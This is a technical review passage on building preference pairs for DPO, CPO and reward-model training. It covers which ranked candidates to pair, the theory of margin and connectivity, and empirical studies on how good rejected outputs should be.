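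Other losses use the ranked list without dividing it into pairs. The loss that *Ordinal Preference Optimization* proposes adapts a search-engine measure that rewards putting the best items near the top of a list. It reached an average of 80.85% on Mistral-7B and 60.17% on Qwen2-0.5B. On Mistral-7B, most of the improvement over best-against-worst pairing thus came from using more of the responses, and only 1.6 points came from the new loss. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) argues similarly that, in training image generators, a pairwise loss can push down a strong image because of one noisy comparison, whereas a loss over the whole list gives each image a finite target based on how it compares with the other candidates.

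### The reward that each scheme teaches

Experiments with a few schemes and models can't show what is lost in general. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyzed mathematically what a reward model would learn from an unlimited supply of such pairs, assuming a scorer that never makes a mistake.

Their answer depends on an output's quantile $F$, the share of the generator's outputs for that prompt that are no better, so $F=0.9$ is the 90th percentile. Suppose the developer draws $N$ candidates and scores are continuous, so there are no ties. For the best candidate to be at quantile $F$, one of the $N$ must be there and the other $N-1$ must be below it, which gives a density of $NF^{N-1}$. By the same reasoning, the worst candidate has a density of $N(1-F)^{N-1}$.

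The mathematics is simplest if the rejected output is the worst of a separate batch of $N$, so that the two sides are independent. The Bradley-Terry loss then has an exact minimum, at which the reward is the logarithm of how often an output is chosen divided by how often it is rejected. This is the same ratio that appears in Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO. Here it gives

$$r(F)=\log\frac{NF^{N-1}}{N(1-F)^{N-1}}=(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F},$$

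plus a constant that has no effect. If the rejected output is instead a random draw from the generator, the reward is $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant.

Both expressions increase with $F$, so a better output always gets a higher reward. Pukdee and colleagues also prove this for a finite set of outputs. The pairs therefore preserve the true ranking, even though they contain no scores and leave out most of the candidates. The middle of the ranking can be recovered without pairing outputs with their near neighbours. An output at the 60th percentile is chosen slightly more often and rejected slightly less often than one at the 50th, and this difference can be detected with enough data.

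As with DPO, the size of the score gaps is lost, because the reward depends only on rank within the generator's output.

For three candidates, the independent best-against-worst formula gives $2\log(F/(1-F))$. The table shows this reward at several quantiles and, for comparison, the value for random rejected outputs, set to zero at the median.

| Quantile $F$ | Best against independent worst | Best against independent random |
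|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.39 | −3.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +4.39 | +1.18 |

With best-against-worst pairing, an output at the 90th percentile has a reward 4.39 higher than the median output, which means a 98.8% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. With best-against-random pairing, the difference is 1.18, or a 76% chance. Best-against-random pairing separates poor outputs from average ones much more strongly than it separates average outputs from good ones, while best-against-worst pairing separates both equally.

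In practice, both sides of a pair come from the same batch, so the learned reward has no finite target. If the best and worst outputs came from separate batches of three, the chosen output would be worse than the rejected one in one pair out of 20, and these reversed pairs would stop the learned reward from growing without limit. A perfect scorer never produces a reversed pair within a single batch. Pukdee and colleagues show that, if the reward model's outputs are bounded, what it learns from real best-against-worst pairs approaches the target for separate batches as $N$ grows.

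They prove that the distance shrinks exponentially with $N$, but the rate depends on how likely the generator is to draw the best and the worst output. Those probabilities are tiny for free text, so the exponential rate is not very informative for batches of 8 or 16. The formula is more useful as a guide to the shape of the reward than for predicting its values.

### How often an output is discarded

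With three candidates, best-against-worst pairing discards the middle one. An output at quantile $F$ is in the middle when one of the other two is better and the other is worse. Since each is worse with probability $F$, this happens with probability $2F(1-F)$. The pairing therefore discards an output at the median 50% of the time and one at the 90th percentile 18% of the time.

With $N$ candidates, an output escapes only if all the others are worse or all are better, so the probability of discarding it is

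$$1-F^{N-1}-(1-F)^{N-1}.$$

| Quantile $F$ | 3 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 52% | 79% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7% | 14% |

Discarding the middle output of three, as Xu and colleagues did, is a mild form of selection because every part of the quality range still appears often in the data. When only the best and worst of 16 candidates are kept, ordinary outputs almost vanish, and even an output at the 90th percentile usually goes unused.

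Comparisons within the middle of the range disappear even faster. Both sides of a best-against-worst pair lie between the 25th and 75th percentiles only if every candidate does, which has a probability of $(1/2)^N$ with $N$ candidates. That is 25% of pairs with two candidates, 12.5% with three and 0.4% with eight. If the developer instead keeps all 28 pairs from eight candidates, 25% of them still fall within this range on average, because each pair is two random outputs put in order.

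### Wider margins against rarer comparisons

Adding more candidates thus has two opposite effects on learning, which Pukdee and colleagues describe with the terms margin and connectivity. Both terms come from their earlier paper, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

The margin, which is the difference between the learned rewards of two outputs, grows in proportion to $N-1$ in the continuous formula. The margin between the median and the 90th percentile is 4.39 with three candidates and 15.4 with eight. A wide margin is useful when data is limited, because a reward model would have to be badly wrong to reverse the order of the two outputs.

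Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter later. For two possible reward functions $f$ and $g$, let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the reward differences they give to the same pair. Connectivity is

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

Here $\inf$ means the least favourable choice of $f$ and $g$. If two reward functions agree on nearly all the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, $\lambda$ is close to zero and we can't tell from the training data which is right. With 32 candidates, for example, best-against-worst pairs give almost no direct information about whether a candidate at the 40th percentile is better or worse than one at the 60th.

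Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy. The part due to limited data has the form

$$\frac{C(n)}{N^2\,\lambda},$$

where $C(n)$ shrinks as the number of training pairs $n$ grows. Raising $N$ increases $N^2$ but tends to reduce $\lambda$. With few pairs the wider margins are worth having, whereas with many pairs $C(n)$ is already small and extra candidates bring little.

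The theory is less complete for best-against-worst pairing than for random rejected outputs. A proof that connectivity falls would need an upper limit on $\lambda$ that shrinks as $N$ grows. The limit Pukdee and colleagues derive for best-against-worst pairing does not shrink, so the claim relies on the intuition above and on measurements, which show connectivity falling as $N$ grows.

### Testing the trade-off

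Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data, with 16 items and a small neural network as the true reward. They paired the best of $N$ with an independent random item and trained reward models on varying numbers of pairs. With few pairs, larger $N$ gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, $N=2$ did at least as well as any larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it beat $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points.

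The second test used real prompts from UltraFeedback, with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An existing reward model provided the true preferences, and the researchers trained a new one to reproduce them. A larger $N$ again helped when there were few pairs. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The 8,192-pair dataset required half as many generated responses, 16,384 rather than 32,768.

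This time, small $N$ caught up with large $N$ but never overtook it. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the test pairs depended less on mid-range comparisons than they did in the artificial data. Best-against-worst pairing beat best-against-random when there were few pairs, and performed about equally when there were many. In these experiments on real text, dropping the middle wasted generated responses but did not reduce accuracy.

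When an automatic scorer supplies the labels, generation often takes most of the compute. This is a reason to draw fewer candidates for each prompt and use more prompts. But both tests assumed that the scorer was always right. If the scorer is noisy, small batches also produce more label errors, which weakens the case for them.

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *West-of-N*. They trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled set of summary comparisons, and it was right 72.5% of the time on human test data. They used it to label pairs of new summaries from an 11-billion-parameter model, then trained reward models on an equal mixture of human-labelled and automatically labelled pairs. The last two rows of the table use 64 summaries per prompt.

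| Automatic pairs added | Agreement with human labels | Win rate of the summary ranked first of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples, better against worse | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best against a random other | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The win rate is how often a separate model prefers the summary that the reward model ranked first to a single ordinary sample. Training on pairs of two random samples made the reward model slightly worse, while best-against-worst pairs clearly improved it. Pace and colleagues attribute this to label errors, but these can't fully explain it. Pairing the best of 64 samples with a random other should give the right order more often than pairing two random samples, yet that scheme had the lowest agreement with people.

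A discarded candidate still influences the result through the quantiles, because the learned rewards of two outputs differ more when more of the generator's outputs fall between them. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing how often candidates from a given part of the score range entered the batch, using four candidates, 512 pairs and random rejected outputs. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring candidates from around the 15th percentile improved accuracy most, and adding high-scoring ones from around the 85th percentile reduced it substantially. They attribute this to mediocre answers lying between harmful and acceptable ones, which widens the margin that matters for safety. On general chat data, however, adding candidates from the middle and upper range lowered accuracy.

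### When to keep the middle

Best-against-worst pairing is a sensible default for DPO or CPO when all the candidates come from the model being trained, the scorer is noisy and prompts are plentiful. It has the fewest label errors, and in translation, adding one middle output made no clear difference. How low the rejected output should score is a separate choice. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) explores it by training on all 21 pairings of seven positions in the score distribution.

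If the candidates come from several sources or the worst is often very poor, the results on Mistral-7B are a good reason to try pairing the best output with each of the others. The scores already exist, so the only extra work is training on more outputs. A developer can also use only some of the possible pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating a large pool and choosing the most informative pairs within a fixed budget. The method is meant for data where every pair needs its own label, so it saves less when one score per output ranks them all.

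Scarce prompts are another reason to use more of each list, but extra pairs from the same prompt are a poor substitute for new prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a small sonnet-generation test in which one pair from each of 65 prompts improved chrF over SFT by 0.28 points, while 325 pairs from the same prompts brought no improvement. Both effects are tiny, so the test mainly shows that the amount of information did not grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

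There is more reason to keep middle-ranked outputs when training a reward model than when training the language model directly. A reward model may later have to rank outputs of any quality, but best-against-worst pairs from large batches include few comparisons between two ordinary outputs. Using smaller batches, or every pair in a batch, would supply more of these comparisons. Given the results of Pace and colleagues, a developer should do this only if the scorer is reliable on close pairs, and should otherwise pair only the best and worst outputs.

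The middle ranks matter for any task that depends on fine distinctions, such as choosing between a correct translation and one with a slightly wrong tense. The best and worst outputs may differ in many ways, whereas two outputs a few ranks apart may differ in only one. Adjacent ranks give the finest distinctions but the least reliable labels, so it is safer to pair outputs a fixed number of ranks apart or to require a minimum score gap.

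Whichever scheme is used to add middle-ranked responses, the developer should track how often each kind of comparison appears. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The model has a single adjustable parameter, so it can't raise the probability of the middle response without lowering that of the best. With ten comparisons of each kind, DPO gave the best response a probability of 0.48, the highest of the three. With 50 comparisons of middle against worst and only five of each other kind, the best response had the lowest probability, 0.21. A large language model has far more freedom, but similar outputs share much of their text and their probabilities tend to move together. Giving every prompt the same total weight, and every rank comparison a similar share of it, guards against this problem and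 has no downside.

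## How good the rejected output should be

With best-against-worst pairing, the rejected output gets worse as the number of candidates grows. The worst of three is usually only somewhat below average, while the worst of 200 is a rare failure. Researchers who varied the quality of the rejected output reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One group working on chat and another on translation got the best results with moderately flawed rejected outputs. A third group found that the quality hardly mattered, and the developers of Olmo 3 deliberately made it as low as they could. These groups tested different parts of the quality range and took their outputs from different sources, which explains much of the conflict.

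### Two hundred samples per prompt

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues drew between 5 and 400 responses per prompt from the model they were about to train. They scored the responses with a reward model, paired the best with the worst and trained with DPO. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. An automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is adjusted for answer length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 23.75% before training. The middle column below gives the average position of the worst response if scores follow a normal distribution.

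| Samples per prompt | Worst response, standard deviations below the mean | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 42.01% |

Drawing more than 20 samples made the trained model worse, even though the chosen responses kept improving. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues took 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring and the ones closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these positions, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B, for 84 runs in all.

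In most cases, the best pair had a chosen output scoring $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected output scoring $\mu-2\sigma$. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best of five samples with the worst. The improvement over rejecting the worst of the same 200 samples was larger. With the top response as the chosen output, moving the rejected output from the minimum up to $\mu-2\sigma$ raised the win rate from 43.11% to 48.12%. Pairs with close scores did badly, and choosing $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu+\sigma$ gave a win rate of only 34.63%. Even so, none of the 84 trained models fell below its starting point.

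A smaller set of runs with 400 samples shows how wide the good range is:

| Rejected output | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| $\mu$ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42% | not applicable |

When the chosen side was the highest-scoring response, a rejected output at $\mu-2\sigma$ worked about as well as an average one. With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring cells could be chance. The drops in win rate at both ends of the range are too large to be chance.

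The 3-point gain over five samples is less certain than the 5-point gain over the worst of 200. Xiao and colleagues also quote the 48.2% that Meng, Xia and Chen reported in 2024 for the same starting model with DPO and five samples. The two teams used much the same recipe, but their results differed by about 3 points.

### Why the very worst output is a poor choice

Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked, but not the best model. For a large number of samples $n$, they approximate the score gap between the best and worst responses as

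$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

They put this gap inside the log-sigmoid of the DPO loss and conclude that the loss saturates as $n$ grows, leaving the model little to learn from. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) makes a related argument for raising the quality of rejected responses. A smaller gap can mean a smaller learned margin $m$, which keeps the pair's weight $\sigma(-m)$ well above zero.

This reasoning holds only if the model's own margin follows the score gap, a condition that *Instruction Quality Matters* states explicitly. Saturation also can't explain the whole result, because a pair with almost no weight wastes data but shouldn't make the model worse than one trained on five samples.

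The lowest-scoring responses probably cause a different problem. Under a normal distribution, the lowest of 400 scores is only about one standard deviation below $\mu-2\sigma$, yet that step lowered the result by 7 points. Moving two standard deviations in the other direction, from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$, lowered it by less than one. Such a sudden drop suggests that the lowest-scoring responses differ in kind from the rest. They may repeat themselves, stop halfway or use the wrong language. A model that almost never produces such answers gains little from learning to avoid them, and they differ from good answers in many ways unrelated to ordinary mistakes. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it would be easy to check by reading a sample of the lowest-scoring responses.

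Choosing the highest-scoring response as the preferred output was much less of a problem. At 200 samples, it worked as well as choosing the response at $\mu+2\sigma$, provided that the rejected output was at $\mu-2\sigma$.

### The worst-of-five shortcut

Locating $\mu-2\sigma$ takes many samples per prompt. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend a simpler rule: choose the best of all $n$ samples and reject the worst of five random ones. Raising $n$ from 5 to 200 steadily improved all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The rule also worked with a second reward model.

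They describe the worst of five samples as a proxy for $\mu-2\sigma$, but under a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. It takes about 27 samples for the worst to average two standard deviations below. The worst of five scores below $\mu-2\sigma$ for 11% of prompts and between $\mu-2\sigma$ and $\mu$ for 86%. So using the worst of five probably works because nearly any output in that range is good enough to serve as the rejected one.

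In ordinary best-against-worst pairing, the worst candidate averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three candidates, 1.42 with eight and 1.77 with 16. All three values are within the good range, which explains how this pairing can work well in small batches and fail in large ones.

### Nine translation datasets

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran a similar test in translation, using the 50 samples per sentence they had drawn from ALMA-13B. They set three quality levels for each of the chosen and rejected sides by picking outputs at different distances from the model's ordinary translation in the ranking, then combined the levels into nine datasets. The ordinary translations averaged 93.1 on XCOMET. The table gives each level's average score and, in brackets, that score as a percentage of 93.1.

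| Level | Rejected output | Chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75.4 (81%) | 93.6 (101%) |
| Middle | 84.5 (91%) | 95.8 (103%) |
| High | 92.2 (99%) | 98.2 (105%) |

ALMA-13B, trained with CPO on each dataset, did best when the chosen outputs were at about 105% of the model's usual quality and the rejected outputs at about 90%. Results were worse when the chosen outputs were too poor, when the rejected outputs were very poor or very good, and when the gap between the two was too wide.

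Using very poor rejected outputs lowered the final score only slightly. Before training, the model's average XCOMET score on the WMT 2022 test set was about 89.9. Training on the best chosen outputs and the worst rejected ones raised it to 90.9. The best combination reached about 91.2, so using the worst rejected outputs gave up roughly a quarter of the gain. XCOMET scores were used both to select the pairs and to evaluate the result, so a difference of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

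The 90% figure is also approximate. The rejected side had only three levels, 81%, 91% and 99%, so the best level could be somewhat above or below 90%.

By the same measure, the dataset Xu and colleagues built from three sources was already close to the best setting. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' rebuilt version, chosen outputs averaged 104% of ALMA's usual score and rejected outputs 94%. This gives some direct support for using good but flawed translations as the rejected side. Xu and colleagues' own comparison with artificially damaged sentences could not provide that support.

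As with the damaged sentences, CPO's SFT term, which DPO lacks, may explain why very poor rejected outputs did so little harm here.

### Varying one side at a time

Pan and colleagues compared the two sides of the pair. They gathered five existing responses to each prompt, mostly from other models, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, with DPO, keeping one side fixed while varying the other. They averaged each result over three runs.

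The table shows their results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, with average reward scores in brackets. The last column averages their other four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best (−0.93) | High (−3.22) | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best (−0.93) | Medium (−4.18) | 34.2 | 69.9 |
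| Best (−0.93) | Low (−4.90) | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best (−0.93) | Worst (−8.54) | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High (−3.22) | Worst (−8.54) | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium (−4.18) | Worst (−8.54) | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low (−4.90) | Worst (−8.54) | 25.8 | 68.3 |

The quality of the chosen response affected AlpacaEval 2 scores far more than the quality of the rejected one. Improving the chosen response from low quality to the best added 10.7 points, while replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst one added 2.9. The gains per point of reward were 2.7 and 0.5, respectively.

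On the other four benchmarks, the difference between the two sides was smaller. The same changes added about 3 points on the chosen side and about 2 on the rejected side. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, changing the rejected response moved the four-benchmark average by about half a point, while changing the chosen one moved it by more than 2 points. Pan and colleagues are right that the chosen side matters more, but the UltraFeedback results don't show that the rejected side is unimportant outside AlpacaEval.

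When the choice of rejected response made a difference, rejecting the worst one usually worked best. This seems to contradict what Xiao and colleagues found, but the worst of five responses is usually much better than the worst of 200.

Changing either side also changes the score gap, so Pan and colleagues ran another test to separate the effects of response quality and the gap. They kept the chosen responses identical and swapped the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6 to 33.0, and in a second dataset, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant helped much more, adding 8.7 points with a gap of about 3.5 and 7.1 points with a gap of about 1.4.

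Where the responses come from could matter more than how good the rejected one is. For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues generated eight responses with the model itself and paired the best one with the original chosen response. The higher-scoring of the two became the chosen output, and the other, also a strong response, became the rejected one. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, although truthfulness fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

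### What the theory says about the rejected side

Pan and colleagues explain their results with the formula for the DPO optimum given earlier, which depends on how often an output appears on each side. It follows from a short calculation. Take two outputs $y$ and $y'$ for the same prompt. If the two sides are independent draws, $y$ is chosen over $y'$ with a frequency proportional to $p_w(y)\,p_l(y')$, and $y'$ is chosen over $y$ with a frequency proportional to $p_w(y')\,p_l(y)$. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the share of these comparisons that $y$ wins, which requires

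$$m=\log\frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)}-\log\frac{p_w(y')}{p_l(y')}.$$

In DPO, $m$ is also $\beta\log\rho(y)-\beta\log\rho(y')$. Matching the two expressions gives the earlier formula, which multiplies each output's starting probability by $(p_w/p_l)^{1/\beta}$ before normalisation.

The formula requires the two sides to be independent for each prompt, which isn't true of the best and worst outputs from the same batch. Outputs that appear on one side must also sometimes appear on the other, or the ratio becomes zero or infinite. The model must also be able to adjust each output's probability separately, and training must reach the exact minimum.

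Under these conditions, changing the kind of nonsense in the rejected outputs has little effect if the chosen outputs stay the same. Nonsense almost never appears on the chosen side, so its ratio is close to zero either way, and the optimum is nearly the same.

The formula gives much weaker support to the idea that the chosen outputs limit the trained model. Pan and colleagues note that if $\beta=1$ and the frozen starting model writes the rejected outputs, the optimum is exactly $p_w$, the distribution of the chosen outputs. But they trained with $\beta=0.1$, which raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the optimum can go well beyond the chosen data.

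Consider a translator that includes every detail of the source half the time. One weaker system does so 40% of the time and supplies the chosen outputs. Another does so 30% of the time and supplies the rejected ones. Perfect SFT on the chosen outputs would lower the translator's rate to 40%. Treating "complete" and "incomplete" as the only two possible outputs, the DPO formula with $\beta=1$ gives odds of

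$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.4/0.3}{0.6/0.7}\approx1.56,$$

or a rate of 61%. With $\beta=0.1$ the odds are about $1.56^{10}\approx83$, or 99%. The optimum depends on the difference between the two systems, and both can be worse than the model being trained.

In one special case, the rejected side really does contribute almost nothing. Pan and colleagues consider training in which the chosen outputs are fixed and each rejected output is a fresh, unselected sample from the current model. For any model,

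$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

because its probabilities always add up to one. If every pair has about the same weight, the downward pushes on the rejected outputs cancel on average. Only the upward push on the chosen outputs remains, along with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. For small $\beta$, DPO is then nearly the same as SFT.

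Their experimental results are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback prompts, SFT on the best responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and this version of DPO scored 37.6. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0. The pushes on the rejected outputs cancel only if those outputs are unselected. If the developer instead uses the worst of five samples, the rejected outputs are worse than average and the pushes no longer cancel.

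### Learning from pairs weaker than the model

Geng and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from two outputs that are both worse than its own. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" is the difference in quality between the two outputs.

In one experiment, researchers started with UltraFeedback and removed every response from models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 57.8, SFT lowered the average to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0.

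In their larger experiment, described earlier, two small models from the same family supply the chosen and rejected outputs. The experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, as Pan and colleagues did, and tried three pairs of models. Tülu averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before DPO.

| Chosen from | Rejected from | Average of the model supplying the chosen side | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
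| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |

The best result came from chosen responses by a model about as good as Tülu, so it is only weak evidence that a model can learn from outputs worse than its own. The other two rows are stronger evidence. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 11.4 points below Tülu, but training on pairs with its answers as the chosen responses still improved Tülu by 2.1 points.

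Many of these pairs appeared to be mislabeled. When GPT-4o judged the pairs from the best dataset, it agreed with the size-based label on only 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, slightly lower than the 63.4 from the original labels. The rejected response evidently doesn't have to be worse every time, as long as it is worse on average.

To find how large the quality gap should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also helped, but brought little further gain once they matched the quality of the model being trained.

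Two datasets left Tülu worse than before training. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen side, and the rejected answers came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other, both much stronger than Tülu. Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, which Geng and colleagues suspect is especially harmful when both are better than what the model being trained would write.

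### Why shared faults help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each input $x$ is a vector of independent normal random numbers. A true rule, the unit vector $\theta^*$, gives $x$ the label 1 if their inner product is positive or zero, and 0 otherwise. A stronger teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen labels, and a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected ones. A student trains to prefer the stronger teacher's labels.

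With the loss they use, which is the difference of the two log-probabilities without a sigmoid around it, the average update points in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Everything the two teachers share cancels, including their common mistakes. Since $\theta_c$ is closer to the true rule, what remains always points partly towards $\theta^*$, but it also contains the errors that the teachers don't share.

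Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. Scale all three vectors to length 1 and write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of them perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Training helps at first if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle>0.$$

The first term is the useful part of the difference between the teachers. The second is the harm when their unshared errors reinforce the student's. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the harm is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions and the right amount of training, the student improves with high probability, even if it started out better than both teachers.

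A numerical example shows how much the shared errors matter. Suppose the cosines are 0.8 for the student, 0.5 for the stronger teacher and 0.3 for the weaker one. Their accuracies are then 79.5%, 66.7% and 59.7%. If the student's errors are unrelated to the teachers', following the average update gives these accuracies:

| The two teachers' errors | Student at the best stopping point | Student after unlimited training |
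|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other | 79.6% | 54.9% |
| In the same direction | 88.5% | 86.8% |

The quality gap is the same in both rows, but most of the difference between the teachers' outputs is about quality only when the teachers make the same kinds of errors. When their errors are unrelated, the student learns mostly from differences that are irrelevant to quality, so it gains almost nothing and soon starts to get worse.

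Language models are far more complicated than this example, but it suggests why pairing outputs from two models in the same family works well, and why a rejected output that shares most of the chosen output's faults can be useful. It also suggests why the very worst samples fail as rejected outputs, since a broken answer differs from a good one in many ways that have little to do with ordinary quality.

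### Deliberately weak rejected outputs in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* applies delta learning to a harder problem, building preference data for the reasoning version of its models. The developers first tried more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, but this made their model worse. They instead used Qwen3 32B's answers as the chosen outputs and paired them with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. The final dataset covered 200,000 prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and science.

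They wanted the rejected answers to be as poor as possible, so that the gap between chosen and rejected would be wide. They filtered unsuitable topics out of the chosen answers, along with text in which the model identified itself as another company's. They left the rejected answers unfiltered, reasoning that a faulty one might provide a useful contrast.

DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 43.9 to 50.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 45.8 to 48.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The developers trained for a single pass and tuned the dataset size, because stopping early was important. That fits the simplified theory, in which a student can overshoot even when the pairs point in the right direction.

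These gains show that very weak rejected answers can work, but not that weaker is better. Testing that would require a comparison with, for example, a 4-billion-parameter model on the rejected side. The plateau that Geng and colleagues found suggests that the choice of rejected model would make little difference once the gap was wide enough.

Training on the same data can also fail for reasons unrelated to the data's quality. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The first DPO run made the model less accurate than it was after SFT, although the same recipe had not done this to an ordinary model. DPO helped only after the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the sub-networks. A single bad training run is therefore poor evidence that the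 rejected outputs were too weak.

### Where the studies differ

| Study | Task and loss | Who wrote the outputs | Rejected outputs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Chat, DPO | The model being trained | From the worst of 400 to just below the chosen one | Both extremes do badly |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Translation, CPO | The model being trained | 81%, 91% and 99% of its usual score | 91% is best, by a little |
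| Pan and colleagues | Chat and other benchmarks, DPO | Mostly other models | Second-best to worst of five | Small effect, worst often best |
| Geng and colleagues | 11 benchmarks, DPO | Two models from one family | Ordinary answers from weak to strong models | The gap must be large enough |
| *Olmo 3* | Reasoning, DPO | Two models from one family | Ordinary answers from a very weak model | Works well |

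None of these studies supports using a rejected output that is almost as good as the chosen one. Xiao and colleagues got their lowest win rates from such pairs. In the translation experiment, a rejected side at 99% of the usual quality did worse than one at 91%, and in the Qwen experiments, datasets with small gaps brought the smallest gains. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a comparison of methods for selecting response pairs, also concludes that strong chosen responses are not enough if the rejected ones are too strong. Label errors must be part of the problem, since they are most common when scores are close.

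The findings conflict on how bad a rejected output can be before it stops being useful. The two groups that found a lower limit both used samples from the model they were training, so a very low score meant that the output was unusual for that model. In Olmo 3, the rejected answers were poor but typical of the small model that wrote them. They probably resembled the chosen answers in format and approach but had more reasoning errors. A typical answer from a weak model and an unusual answer from a strong one can get the same score, but a model may learn very different things from them.

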